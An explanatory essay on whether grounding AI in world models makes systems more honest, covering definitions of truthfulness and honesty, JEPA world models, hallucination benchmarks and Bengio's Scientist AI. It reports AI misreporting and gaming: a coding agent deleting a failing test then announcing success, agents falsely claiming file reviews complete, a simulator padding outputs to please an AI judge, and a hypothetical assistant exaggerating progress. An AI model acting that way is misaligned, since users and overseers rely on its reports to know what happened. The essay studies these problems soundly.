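# Does grounding in world models make AI systems more honest, or only more capable?

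## What it means for an AI to know, to report and to be grounded

An artificial intelligence (AI) system may give a false answer because its picture of the world is wrong, or because its answer doesn't match a picture that is right. Much current research tries to improve the picture by training systems to predict video and other sensor data, putting them in control of robots, or connecting them to tools such as search engines. These methods are collectively called grounding. A grounded system should be more capable, but researchers disagree about whether it will also be more honest. This matters in practice because people now give AI systems long tasks and often learn what happened only from the system's own report.

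Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands for a programmer, show the problem on a small scale. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reproduces a session in which an agent was updating a program's integration tests, which check that the parts of the program work together. One test was failing, and the agent deleted it. In its reasoning, the text it generates before it replies, the agent wrote, "There's one test that I removed". It then told the user "Integration Tests Converted", with a green tick, and counted 16 converted tests in the same file.

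*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session that would have looked much the same to the user. A programmer complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and wrote that the tables would now exist. The programmer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent reread its code only after that, and found that the code was discarding every database instruction because each one began with a comment. Nothing in the session suggests that the agent had noticed this earlier. A better picture of its own code would have prevented this false report, whereas in the case of the deleted test the agent already had the relevant fact.

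Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of real programming sessions, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Zhang used the same collection and found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. The figures differ so much partly because Zhang counted only flagrant or consequential cases. The larger figure also includes honest mistakes, like the one about the database, so it is not a rate of dishonesty.

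### Truthfulness and honesty

Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, give the two faults separate names. A truthful system states only what is true. An honest system states only what it believes. They add a third term, "undeluded", for a system that believes only what is true. Written as implications, for every statement S:

- Truthful: the system states S ⇒ S is true.
- Honest: the system states S ⇒ the system believes S.
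- Undeluded: the system believes S ⇒ S is true.

Honesty and freedom from delusion together guarantee truthfulness, because a system that says only what it believes, and believes only what is true, says only what is true. No other pair guarantees the remaining property. A system can be truthful and honest but hold false beliefs that it never states. It can also be truthful and undeluded but dishonest, if it presents a lucky guess as a belief. A system that has no beliefs and never speaks passes all three tests, so developers also have to require answers. In a fuller sense, honesty also covers confidence, so a speaker who is 60% sure but sounds certain is misreporting a belief.

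Evans and colleagues favour truthfulness as the public standard for AI, mainly because outsiders can check a statement against the world more easily than against a belief. They also point out that demanding honesty alone leaves a loophole. If training rewards a system both for honesty and for some convenient falsehood, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Honesty is also harder to judge in systems with many parts. When a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something that colleagues know to be false, it is hard to say who lied. A similar problem already exists in AI systems. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its Claude Opus 5 model can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents it starts, without verifying them.

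An AI can also mislead users by leaving something out. Smyth and colleagues asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, then checked the logs to see which files each agent had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not open every file. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. A rule against asserting what one does not believe would prohibit the claims of completeness but not the silent reports, although both give the user the same false impression.

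Deception is a narrower idea than either of these. It means causing someone to hold a false belief because that serves the deceiver's goal. Smyth and colleagues deliberately make no inference about intent. In the session with the deleted test, what the agent reported did not match what it had recorded, but the session does not show whether the mismatch served a goal.

Developers already measure accuracy and honesty separately, and the results can diverge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's pre-release tests, gives the model a score on factual questions close to that of its predecessor, Mythos 5, and higher than that of any other Claude model. It also describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. The model more often follows instructions to assert something false when it judges the harm to be low. Measures of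 honesty can also differ from one another, as the model was less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

### Training, and what a model can know

A language model learns in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, it learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Learning facts helps with this, since a model that has learned some chemistry will predict a chemistry textbook better. But the model is trained to predict what people wrote, whether or not it is true, including pages that repeat a superstition as well as pages that debunk it.

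Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant, partly by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes scores based on human preference, which developers collect by asking people to compare answers, from scores based on automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

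Neither kind of score directly compares an answer with what the model has represented internally. A human judge sees the answer and whatever evidence is available, while a test suite checks the code but not the message that comes with it. Tang and colleagues suggest that such rewards may favour correct code and the appearance of finishing the task, while honest self-reporting is harder to measure. Their data support this only weakly. In 20,574 programming sessions, misreported work featured in 22.58% of the breakdowns that made a developer object, and its share grew between February 2025 and April 2026 while the share of faulty code shrank. But breakdowns of all kinds became rarer over the period, so a larger share doesn't necessarily mean more false reports. The trend also lost statistical significance when the researchers analysed agents inside code editors and agents on the command line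 separately.

Qwen-AgentWorld simulates software environments by predicting what a tool will return. Yang and colleagues report that it learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. The reward made its output less faithful to the world, even though predicting the world was its only task.

Calling a system honest assumes that it knows or believes something. Evans and colleagues take no firm position on when to ascribe beliefs to an AI, but they expect a good method to ascribe beliefs that predict what the system does where it acts competently and that correspond to the computations causing its behaviour. A modest sense of "know" follows, in which a system knows a fact if it represents the fact and uses it. By that standard, the coding agent knew that the test was failing, since it recorded the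 failure and removed that particular test. We can leave open whether it had a belief in the full sense that a person does.

A system's latent knowledge is information that it represents and uses but may not state. Researchers look for it with probes, small classifiers that read a property such as the truth of a statement from a network's internal activity. Smyth and colleagues compare the report with the log instead of examining the model's internals. Their method is easier to apply but establishes less, because a fact can appear in text that a model has processed without the model using it, and an agent that has opened many files may lose track of which ones. Some of the false claims of completeness could therefore be mistakes.

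### World models and three routes to grounding

A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen, including what would follow from its own actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, describes the core of a world model as predicting the next state from the current state and an action. For example, if a cup near the edge of a table is pushed, the model predicts that the cup will end up on the floor. Useful world models also chain predictions into long sequences, predict different results for different actions, and follow the laws of their domain. The most advanced kind in the survey's scheme also revises itself when its predictions fail.

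The meaning of "world model" varies between fields. Computer vision researchers may use the term for a video generator and judge it by how faithful the pictures look, while reinforcement learning researchers ask whether a world model helps an agent perform a task. Chu and colleagues judge it by the quality of the decisions it supports. None of these tests covers what the system tells anyone. But a world model can include people, since the survey counts beliefs, goals and norms among the things to predict. A system that models these well can work out what a listener will conclude from a sentence, which helps it explain things clearly but also mislead people.

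Grounding ties a system's representations to the world by one of three routes.

Predicting sensor data is the most passive kind of grounding. A text contains only what somebody noticed and wrote down, while a camera also records what nobody thought worth describing. When the system predicts the next frame wrongly, the correction comes from the recording, not from an author's opinion. But watching is a limited way to learn about causes, because two things can occur together without either causing the other.

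Acting with a body helps an AI system learn about causes. A robot that pushes a cup finds out what pushing does. It can also choose where to gather experience, and Chu and colleagues note that such experience improves a world model in the situations that matter most for decisions.

Tools return facts on request, such as a search result, a sum or the outcome of a test run. These facts are newer or more specific than anything in the training text. Tools usually don't change the model's parameters, so the benefit lasts only while the result remains in the text the model is working from.

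In the session with the deleted test, the tool route worked and the agent received the failing result. The problem arose between receiving that result and writing the report. All three routes act first on the system's picture of the world, but they may still affect honesty indirectly. For example, other people can check a report against a log of tool calls.

### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how far a better picture can go without any gain in honesty. Suppose that a system answers yes/no questions. Let b be the share of its beliefs that are true, and h the share of its answers that match its beliefs, and suppose that the two are independent. Then

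share of true answers = bh + (1 − b)(1 − h).

The first term covers true beliefs that the system reports faithfully. The second covers false beliefs that it misreports, which produces a true answer on a yes/no question because the opposite of a false belief is true.

| True beliefs (b) | Answers that match belief (h) | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 66% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 90% |
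| 0.7 | 0.3 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 34% |

Raising b from 0.7 to 0.9 with h fixed at 0.9 increases the share of true answers from 66% to 82%. Users would notice the improvement and might well describe the system as more honest, but it still misreports one belief in ten. They could not discover their mistake from the score alone, because a perfectly honest system with 82% true beliefs would also score 82%.

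Honesty also matters more as knowledge improves. Raising h from 0.9 to 1.0 adds four percentage points to the share of true answers when b is 0.7, and eight when b is 0.9. When h is below 0.5, the system contradicts its beliefs most of the time, so it gives fewer true answers as those beliefs improve, as the last two rows show.

All of this assumes that b and h are independent. They may not be in real systems, and much of the argument over grounding concerns how the two are connected.

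### Four positions

Some argue that contact with the world makes a system more truthful because it corrects errors that text leaves in place. Others focus on incentives, and argue that a predictor is honest if its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, since it then has no stake in how people use them. Sceptics reply that a better world model does not solve the reporting problem. The part of the system that answers questions, the reporter, may learn to give the answer a human would reach from the visible evidence, regardless of what the system itself has worked out. The most pessimistic view is that a better world model makes a system better at deceiving people, because a system with its own goals can use an accurate picture of its listeners to mislead them.

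These positions differ on questions that evidence can address. If models never failed to state facts they held, the sceptics would have little to worry about. If models do sometimes fail to, it matters whether tools and bodies reduce false reports as well as false beliefs, and whether a predictor stays indifferent to outcomes once people use it to make decisions. Developers can reward honest answers during training when they can check the facts, but they most need honesty when they can't, and it is uncertain how much the training carries over to those cases.

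## The case that contact with the world makes a system more truthful

The idea that an AI system needs contact with the world is older than language models. In "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains one unknown string of characters with other unknown strings, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. Harnad argued that a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position. He proposed connecting a basic set of symbols to the senses through detectors that pick out the features of things such as horses or stripes. A system with those two detectors could learn "zebra" from the description "striped horse" and recognise the first zebra it saw.

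Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied similar reasoning to language models in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020). In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable, and a clever octopus taps it. The octopus learns the patterns in the messages well enough to impersonate one of the islanders in small talk. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't work out which reply would help. Bender and Koller conclude that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of language alone. They leave open the possibility that it could learn meaning from text combined with something else, such as images.

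If this is right, a text-only system can check a statement only against other statements. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has built a research programme on giving machines something besides text to learn from. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he asked how machines could learn as efficiently as animals and people do, and proposed a design with six modules. A configurator sets up the other five for each task (Meta AI, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*). A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts what would follow from possible actions, a cost module scores the predicted results, an actor looks for the actions with the lowest cost, and the remaining module is a short-term memory.

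LeCun has since left Meta to found a company, AMI Labs, around this idea (ABC News, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026). At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). In October, he told an audience in Seoul that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He accepts that language models do well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable.

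These are claims about competence. To get from them to truthfulness, it helps to see how such a system learns.

### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture works

A system could learn from video by trying to draw the next frame pixel by pixel. But much of a frame is unpredictable, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, as Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) point out in *V-JEPA 2*. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a compressed description of the next frame instead. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, give a simple version, with LeCun as a co-author. It learns from recordings of what a camera saw and what actions an agent took, without labels or rewards. Each training step goes as follows:

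1. An encoder turns the current frame, oₜ, into a short list of numbers, zₜ, called an embedding.
2. A predictor takes zₜ and the action aₜ, and produces a guess, ẑₜ₊₁, at the next embedding.
3. The encoder processes the frame that really came next, which gives zₜ₊₁.
4. The training procedure adjusts both networks to shrink the squared distance between guess and result, ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖².

There is a way to cheat at this. If the encoder turns every frame into the same numbers, the predictor is always right and the embeddings are useless. Researchers call this collapse. Maes and colleagues prevent it by adding a second term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

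loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z).

SIGReg projects a batch of embeddings, Z, onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far each projection is from a bell curve. Identical embeddings would score badly, so the encoder has to give different frames different embeddings. The number λ sets how much this term counts.

Collapse is a technical problem that also matters for truthfulness, because a collapsed system makes no prediction errors even though its embedding holds no information about the world. Low error is therefore evidence of an accurate picture only for facts that the embedding has kept.

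After training, a planner can use the predictor to choose actions. The user supplies an image of the goal, such as a block in its target position, and the encoder turns it into an embedding. The planner generates random sequences of actions, runs the predictor on each one, and measures how far the final predicted embedding is from the goal's. It keeps the best sequences, samples new ones close to them, and repeats. The robot carries out only the first action or first few before it looks again and replans, because prediction errors build up over long sequences.

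Assran and colleagues did this at scale. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and predicting the embeddings of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor of robot movements on less than 62 hours of robot video. The resulting planner let robot arms pick up objects and put them down in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. In three tests of reaching for a point in space, the arm came within 4 cm of its goal. Nobody had described the effects of the movements in words or rewarded the system for completing a task.

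### The error-correction argument

The strongest link between this programme and truthfulness is how training corrects errors. Take the false saying that lightning never strikes the same place twice, and suppose that 30% of the passages on the subject repeat it as fact. In pretraining, a language model receives a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the text that came next. Using natural logarithms, its average penalty is 0.61 if it gives the saying a probability of 30%, but 0.93 if it gives it only 5%. Training therefore pushes the model towards repeating the falsehood about as often as people write it.

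Suppose a system is trained to predict video of a tall mast during thunderstorms. If it predicts no second strike, it is penalized each time one occurs. The popularity of the saying that lightning never strikes twice doesn't affect the penalty, because the system's predictions are compared with a recording of what happened to the mast.

The two systems could even use the same formula. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the standard pretraining loss as

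L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p,

where p̂ is the model's distribution and p is the distribution of the training data. If x is text, the best possible model reproduces human writing, errors included. If x is a sensor recording, the best possible model reproduces the course of events.

This is a good argument, but its scope is limited. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training already reduces common misconceptions in language models. They also prove that a model would make errors even if every sentence in its training text were true. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Training on video would help only if the video happened to show the birthdays the model lacked.

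Recorded video is also an imperfect sample of the world, because people stage, edit and animate it. Assran and colleagues filtered their largest source, a collection of YouTube clips, partly to reduce the number of cartoons. An agent that observes the results of its own actions has better evidence, but only about things it can affect and observe.

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton extend the argument from predictions to rewards. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), they object that human raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so a system trained on those judgements can't discover good ideas that the raters fail to recognise. They want agents to learn from measured consequences. A health assistant, for example, could receive rewards based on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. They also argue that a system trained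 to imitate how people reasoned centuries ago would have inherited their mistaken physics, which people corrected by running experiments.

Rewards of this kind would weed out advice that sounds good but doesn't work. But the reward depends on the outcome, not on what the agent says along the way. Suppose the health assistant exaggerates its user's progress, and the encouraged user exercises more. The user's heart rate improves, and training reinforces the exaggeration.

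### Hallucination as a mismatch with a reference world

If false statements come from a false picture of the world, then hallucination is a fault in the world model. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) defends a version of this view. It begins with a model that reads a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Whether this is a hallucination depends on the definition. Someone who studies summaries would say it is, because the reply contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general knowledge would call the reply correct.

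To settle such cases, Liu and colleagues ask evaluators to specify four things:

- a reference world, W, which fixes the possible states, the history so far and the rules;
- a view, V, which is the part of W that the model can see;
- a conflict policy, P, which decides which source wins when sources disagree;
- a truth function, T, which labels each claim true, false or unknown under W and P.

An output hallucinates if and only if T labels at least one of its claims false.

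The scheme helps sort remedies by what they change. Search engines give the model access to more information, and training on observations may bring its internal picture closer to W. Rewarding a model for answering "I don't know" changes only its incentives.

Liu and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for wrong beliefs. They exclude planning errors, where a system has an accurate model of the situation but chooses a bad action, and incentive errors, where a model may represent its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident. Their formal definition doesn't make this distinction. It covers only the claims in the output, so it is really a test of truthfulness. The coding agent that deleted a failing test would count as hallucinating, even though it had recorded the deletion. Liu and colleagues also note that a model with an excellent internal world model could still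 hallucinate by making overconfident statements about things it can observe only in part.

### What HalluWorld found

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) turns the definition into a benchmark. It uses three settings in which software can work out the right answers without hand labeling: small grid worlds with doors, fires and floods (839 questions), chess (350 questions), and logs from an AI agent working at a Linux command line (529 questions about what happened to the files and programs). Some questions require a model to read off something visible or remember an earlier state, and others require it to work out causes and effects or combine several pieces of evidence. In the grid and Linux settings, some questions can't be answered from the evidence, and the correct response is to say so.

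The table gives the share of wrong answers for two of the stronger models, both with extended reasoning switched on.

| Type of question | GPT-5.5, grid | Claude Opus 4.6, grid | GPT-5.5, Linux | Claude Opus 4.6, Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading what is visible | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| Remembering earlier states | 5.9% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Cause and effect | 25.3% | 25.2% | 0.9% | 10.4% |
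| Combining evidence | 2.7% | 4.7% | 1.9% | 9.4% |
| Recognising that one can't tell | 0.1% | 3.4% | 23.1% | 39.4% |

The grid results fit LeCun's diagnosis. Both models read scenes almost perfectly but got about a quarter of the cause-and-effect questions wrong. A better predictor of consequences should help with those questions.

The Linux results suggest a different problem. GPT-5.5 correctly answered at least 97% of the answerable questions of every type, but it also gave a definite answer to almost a quarter of the questions the log could not settle. More facts about Linux would probably not have helped much. These errors needn't be dishonest, since a model may fail to notice a gap in its evidence and so be mistaken about what it knows without misreporting it.

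Some false statements came from too little reasoning. GPT-5.5 got 0.3% of chess questions wrong with extended reasoning and 48.3% without it. The comparison is rough because models without extended reasoning had only 256 tokens for their whole answer. Still, a model can make many more errors in one setting than another with no change in its training.

Liu and colleagues also report that models tend to rely on written notices over what they can observe directly, as one might expect after training on text. The evidence is mixed. In one grid level, an accurate notice board raised the error rate of Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning from 28.4% to 42.0%, while the error rate of OpenAI's o3 fell from 18.8% to 13.7%.

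One experiment comes close to testing contact with the world itself. Liu and colleagues questioned twelve models during a journey through the grid worlds, and also showed them the same states without the journey. GPT-5.5 answered 27.4% of questions wrongly on the journey and 40.7% without it. Four other models also improved by a statistically significant margin, and none got significantly worse. However, a single model, GPT-5.4-mini, had chosen the moves for all of them, so most were following a record of actions and results rather than testing their own predictions. Even on the journey, error rates in worlds with many connected rooms rose by about 6.5 percentage points with each fifth of the route.

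### Does thought need senses?

HalluWorld presents its worlds as text, and the best models answered most questions about unfamiliar layouts correctly. Bender and Koller's octopus, which learns only from the text passing through a cable, should not be able to do that. Some of these models have also learned from images, so the comparison is imperfect, but the result still makes the strongest reading of Bender and Koller hard to maintain.

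The philosopher David Chalmers rejects that reading in "Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?" (2023). He argues that a being with no senses could still think, for instance about mathematics, and that a lack of senses is not enough to show that a language model can't. The model may still lack some concepts, such as those tied to the experience of colour. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen make a related point about reference in "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024). People can talk about a historical figure they know only by name, because other speakers link the name back to its bearer. A language model's words might refer to things in the same way.

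If Chalmers is right, Harnad's dictionary analogy describes language models poorly. The error-correction argument would still hold, because it doesn't depend on whether a model understands what words mean. A model could fully understand the saying about lightning and still have learned to repeat it.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raises a more practical doubt in a feature by 蒋 (2026), *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*. She says that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks. Researchers don't yet know what such a model must represent, or whether representing physical reality would produce general intelligence. Many questions that people put to AI systems concern law, history or other people's intentions. A system that can predict how a cup will fall may be no more accurate about those.

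### Why a well-informed system may still guess

Kalai and colleagues identify a cause of false statements that better knowledge does not remove. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation starts with how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, then

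expected score for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

while "I don't know" always scores 0. Answering wins whenever p is above zero. Even a random date, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, beats an admission of ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold that the test states in advance. Then

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

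This is above zero exactly when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9 points:

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −8.5 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

The result holds however much a model has learned. For example, one model might have learned 50 of the answers to a 100-question test and another 90, with each having a 20% chance of guessing any other answer correctly. If wrong answers carry no penalty and both models maximise their scores, the first makes 40 false statements on average and the second makes 8. The second is far more truthful, but both present every guess as an answer and so misreport their confidence.

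The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it is less certain how much of the hallucination in real models comes from such scoring. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They also reproduce measurements of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers matched how often those answers were right, and afterwards they matched less well. This is consistent with post-training damaging a model's reports of confidence, although one model isn't enough to establish that right-or-wrong scoring was the cause. Giving the model a search engine doesn't change the incentive either, because guessing still raises its expected score whenever the search fails.

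Liu and colleagues reply, in their paper on the definition, that well-judged confidence is not enough. If an agent's picture of a web page leaves out the "Submit" button, the agent can avoid a false statement by admitting that it is unsure how to continue, but it still fails at the task. This is a fair point, and it means developers have to work on knowledge and incentives separately.

### From an accurate picture to an accurate report

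There is therefore a strong case, within limits, that contact with the world makes a system more accurate. Training on observations should correct a false belief if the belief leads to predictions that observations can test and the system's representation keeps the relevant details. In the previous section's worked example, this would raise b, the share of beliefs that are true. The argument gives no reason to expect a change in h, the share of answers that match belief. It rests on the assumption that whatever part of the system produces the answers will use the improved beliefs and report them accurately.

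V-JEPA 2, a video model, shows how that assumption could fail. It predicts embeddings and cannot answer questions in words, so Assran and colleagues connected its encoder to a large language model and trained the combination to answer questions about videos. It did well, scoring 84.0 on PerceptionTest. But a language model still produces the sentences, so the pressures that Kalai and colleagues describe can return at that step.

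In LeCun's full design, an actor chooses whichever actions the world model predicts will have the lowest cost, and those actions include what it says. Such an agent will tell the truth when doing so has the lowest predicted cost, but learning to predict video does not determine the cost function. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI proposal avoids this problem by leaving out the actor.

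## The case that a predictor with no stake in outcomes is honest

Scientist AI is a proposed system that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Its central component, the predictor, is meant to have no stake in the effects of its answers, although a separate guardrail can withhold an answer to prevent harm. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, is developing the system at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base the proposal on the argument that pretraining and reinforcement learning can each give current models goals that nobody chose. In pretraining, models learn to imitate people, who often write to persuade others or protect themselves. Reinforcement learning then rewards the answers that people like.

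Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers are calibrated and non-strategic. Roughly, when a calibrated predictor assigns events a 70% probability, they happen about 70% of the time. A non-strategic predictor bases its answers only on its data and starting assumptions, whatever effects the answers will have. It can still be wrong, because the data may be misleading or too scarce, or because it lacks the computing power to work out what the data imply.

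*Truthful AI* defined honesty by comparing what a system states with what it believes. Bengio and colleagues instead compare a system's statements with the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data and starting assumptions. This standard is more demanding in one way, since a predictor that sincerely reports a badly reasoned view falls short of it. But it leaves out what the network represents internally.

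### Predicting agents without being one

A predictor that models the world has to model liars too. If someone asks what a dishonest car dealer will tell a customer, the right answer may be that the dealer will probably deny the car was in an accident. A predictor that assigns this denial a probability of 90% isn't lying, whereas a language model that plays the dealer and writes the denial has produced the lie itself.

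In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) compare the ideal predictor to the laws of physics, which describe how an apple falls regardless of who is sitting under the tree. They call a system goal-directed if it favours one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it favours winning. A classifier that only fits its data is not goal-directed, but it becomes slightly goal-directed if its designers count errors on one class double. By this definition, a language model is not goal-directed while it only models the distribution of human text. It starts to behave like an agent when someone uses it to generate text, because the people it imitates are agents.

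Scientist AI therefore answers with the probability that a statement is true, not with the words a person would be likely to write next.

### From raw text to a released answer

The first step, which LawZero calls contextualisation, is to rewrite the training data. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the rewritten record states that the website made this claim on a certain date, so the record is true even though the claim is false. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* reserves a separate factual form for direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven mathematical results. Everything else, including remarks such as "Hello!" that are neither true nor false, becomes a record of who said what.

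The truth of each claim then becomes a latent variable, which the system must estimate because it never observes it. When the data contain "S claimed X", a component called the Explainer proposes reasons why S might have said it, such as that S was copying someone or had something to sell. Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to always include "X is true" among the candidates. The predictor has to give each candidate a probability, so it is trained to judge facts even in fields like history, where nearly all the data consist of what people said.

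The training target is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where y is the statement in question, x is the context and Dₙ is the rewritten dataset with its n records. P₀ is the prior, which represents the system's assumptions before it sees any data, and it favours simpler explanations. The predictor, Q, produces an estimate Q(y | x) of this target. Training minimises an objective, J, that must equal zero when Q matches Pₙ on every question and be greater than zero otherwise. Such an objective gives no advantage to bluffing. If the evidence supports 60%, then an answer of 100% costs more than an answer of 60%, unlike in the right-or-wrong tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised.

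Before the system releases an answer, ordinary program code around the predictor, called the scaffold, asks Q a second question. How likely is some specified harm, H, if the system gives this answer, and how likely is it if the system stays silent? The scaffold calculates

added risk = logit Q(H | answer) − logit Q(H | silence), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and counts a negative result as zero. If the added risk reaches a threshold, the guardrail withholds the answer. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm were 1% without the answer, the added risk would be −0.85 − (−4.60) = 3.75, and the user would receive no prediction.

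### A rumour and a measurement

A small example shows what the rewriting is meant to achieve. Suppose that five residents of a town post that the well water contains too much lead, and one laboratory test gives a safe reading. Let X be the statement that the water contains too much lead, and assume the following:

- Before any evidence, X has a probability of 10%.
- A resident who judges independently posts that there is too much lead with a probability of 60% if X is true and 20% if it is false.
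- There is a 50% chance that the later residents all just repeat the first one.
- The test gives a safe reading 5% of the time if X is true and 95% of the time if it is false.

The probability of seeing all five posts is

- 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6⁵ = 0.339 if X is true;
- 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ = 0.100 if X is false.

The posts therefore multiply the odds on X by 0.339/0.100, or about 3.4. A single post would have multiplied them by 3, so the other four add very little. The safe reading multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. The odds were 1 to 9 at the start, which gives

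1/9 × 3.4 × 1/19 ≈ 0.02,

or a probability of about 2%. The last column of the table shows what happens to a reasoner who overlooks the possibility of copying.

| Evidence | Probability of X, allowing for copying | Probability of X, treating posts as independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One post | 25% | 25% |
| Five posts | 27% | 96% |
| Five posts and the test | 2% | 59% |

The same calculation gives a probability of more than 99% that the next resident to post will repeat the rumour. The two answers do not contradict each other, because one is about the residents and the other is about the water. Five of the six texts contain the rumour, and a language model trained on all six would have no separate way to determine whether it was true.

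Fornasiere and colleagues make a similar point about an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. They argue that, after contextualisation, each repetition gives the system more information about the people who make the claim and need not change its estimate of the Earth's shape.

However, the result depends on how well the system judges its sources. If it gave copying a probability of only 1%, it would put the probability of X after the test at 17% instead of 2%. Contextualisation preserves who said what, but the predictor still has to learn who copies whom. The design also assumes that the predictor will find facts useful for explaining text. Bengio and colleagues argue that it will, because one fact can explain what thousands of people wrote, in many languages and at many times. They present this as an unproven assumption to test.

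### Training that ignores consequences

An accurate predictor could still have a reason to influence events. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who wants to predict the World Cup correctly, so predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly.

The same thing can happen to a system that only makes forecasts. Suppose savers trust its forecasts about a bank. If it announces a 10% chance of a run on the bank, the chance really is 10%. If it announces 99%, the forecast frightens savers and the chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts are calibrated, but under the logarithmic penalty described in the previous section, the average penalty is 0.33 for the first and 0.06 for the second. If developers rewarded the system for the accuracy of its forecasts after the event, training would favour the 99% forecast, even though it would probably ruin the bank.

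Consequence-invariant training rules out that reward. Bengio and colleagues require that no part of training, including the choice of which saved version to keep, rewards or selects a predictor based on the actual, expected or desired effects of its answers. The predictor learns only from a fixed set of past records.

The predictor can still learn to predict the effects of its own answers. The scaffold can query it about what would happen if the system announced 10%, or if it announced 99%. Each question has a single answer. When more than one forecast would be accurate if announced, the scaffold chooses by an explicit rule that people can inspect, such as picking the forecast with the lower risk of harm. The choice still influences the world, but it comes from that rule rather than from a preference hidden in the network. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that making sure the predictor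 answers such hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the rule. Take any relabelling, σ, that swaps possible futures while leaving the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. A training objective is consequence-invariant if

J(Q) = J(σQ) for every such σ.

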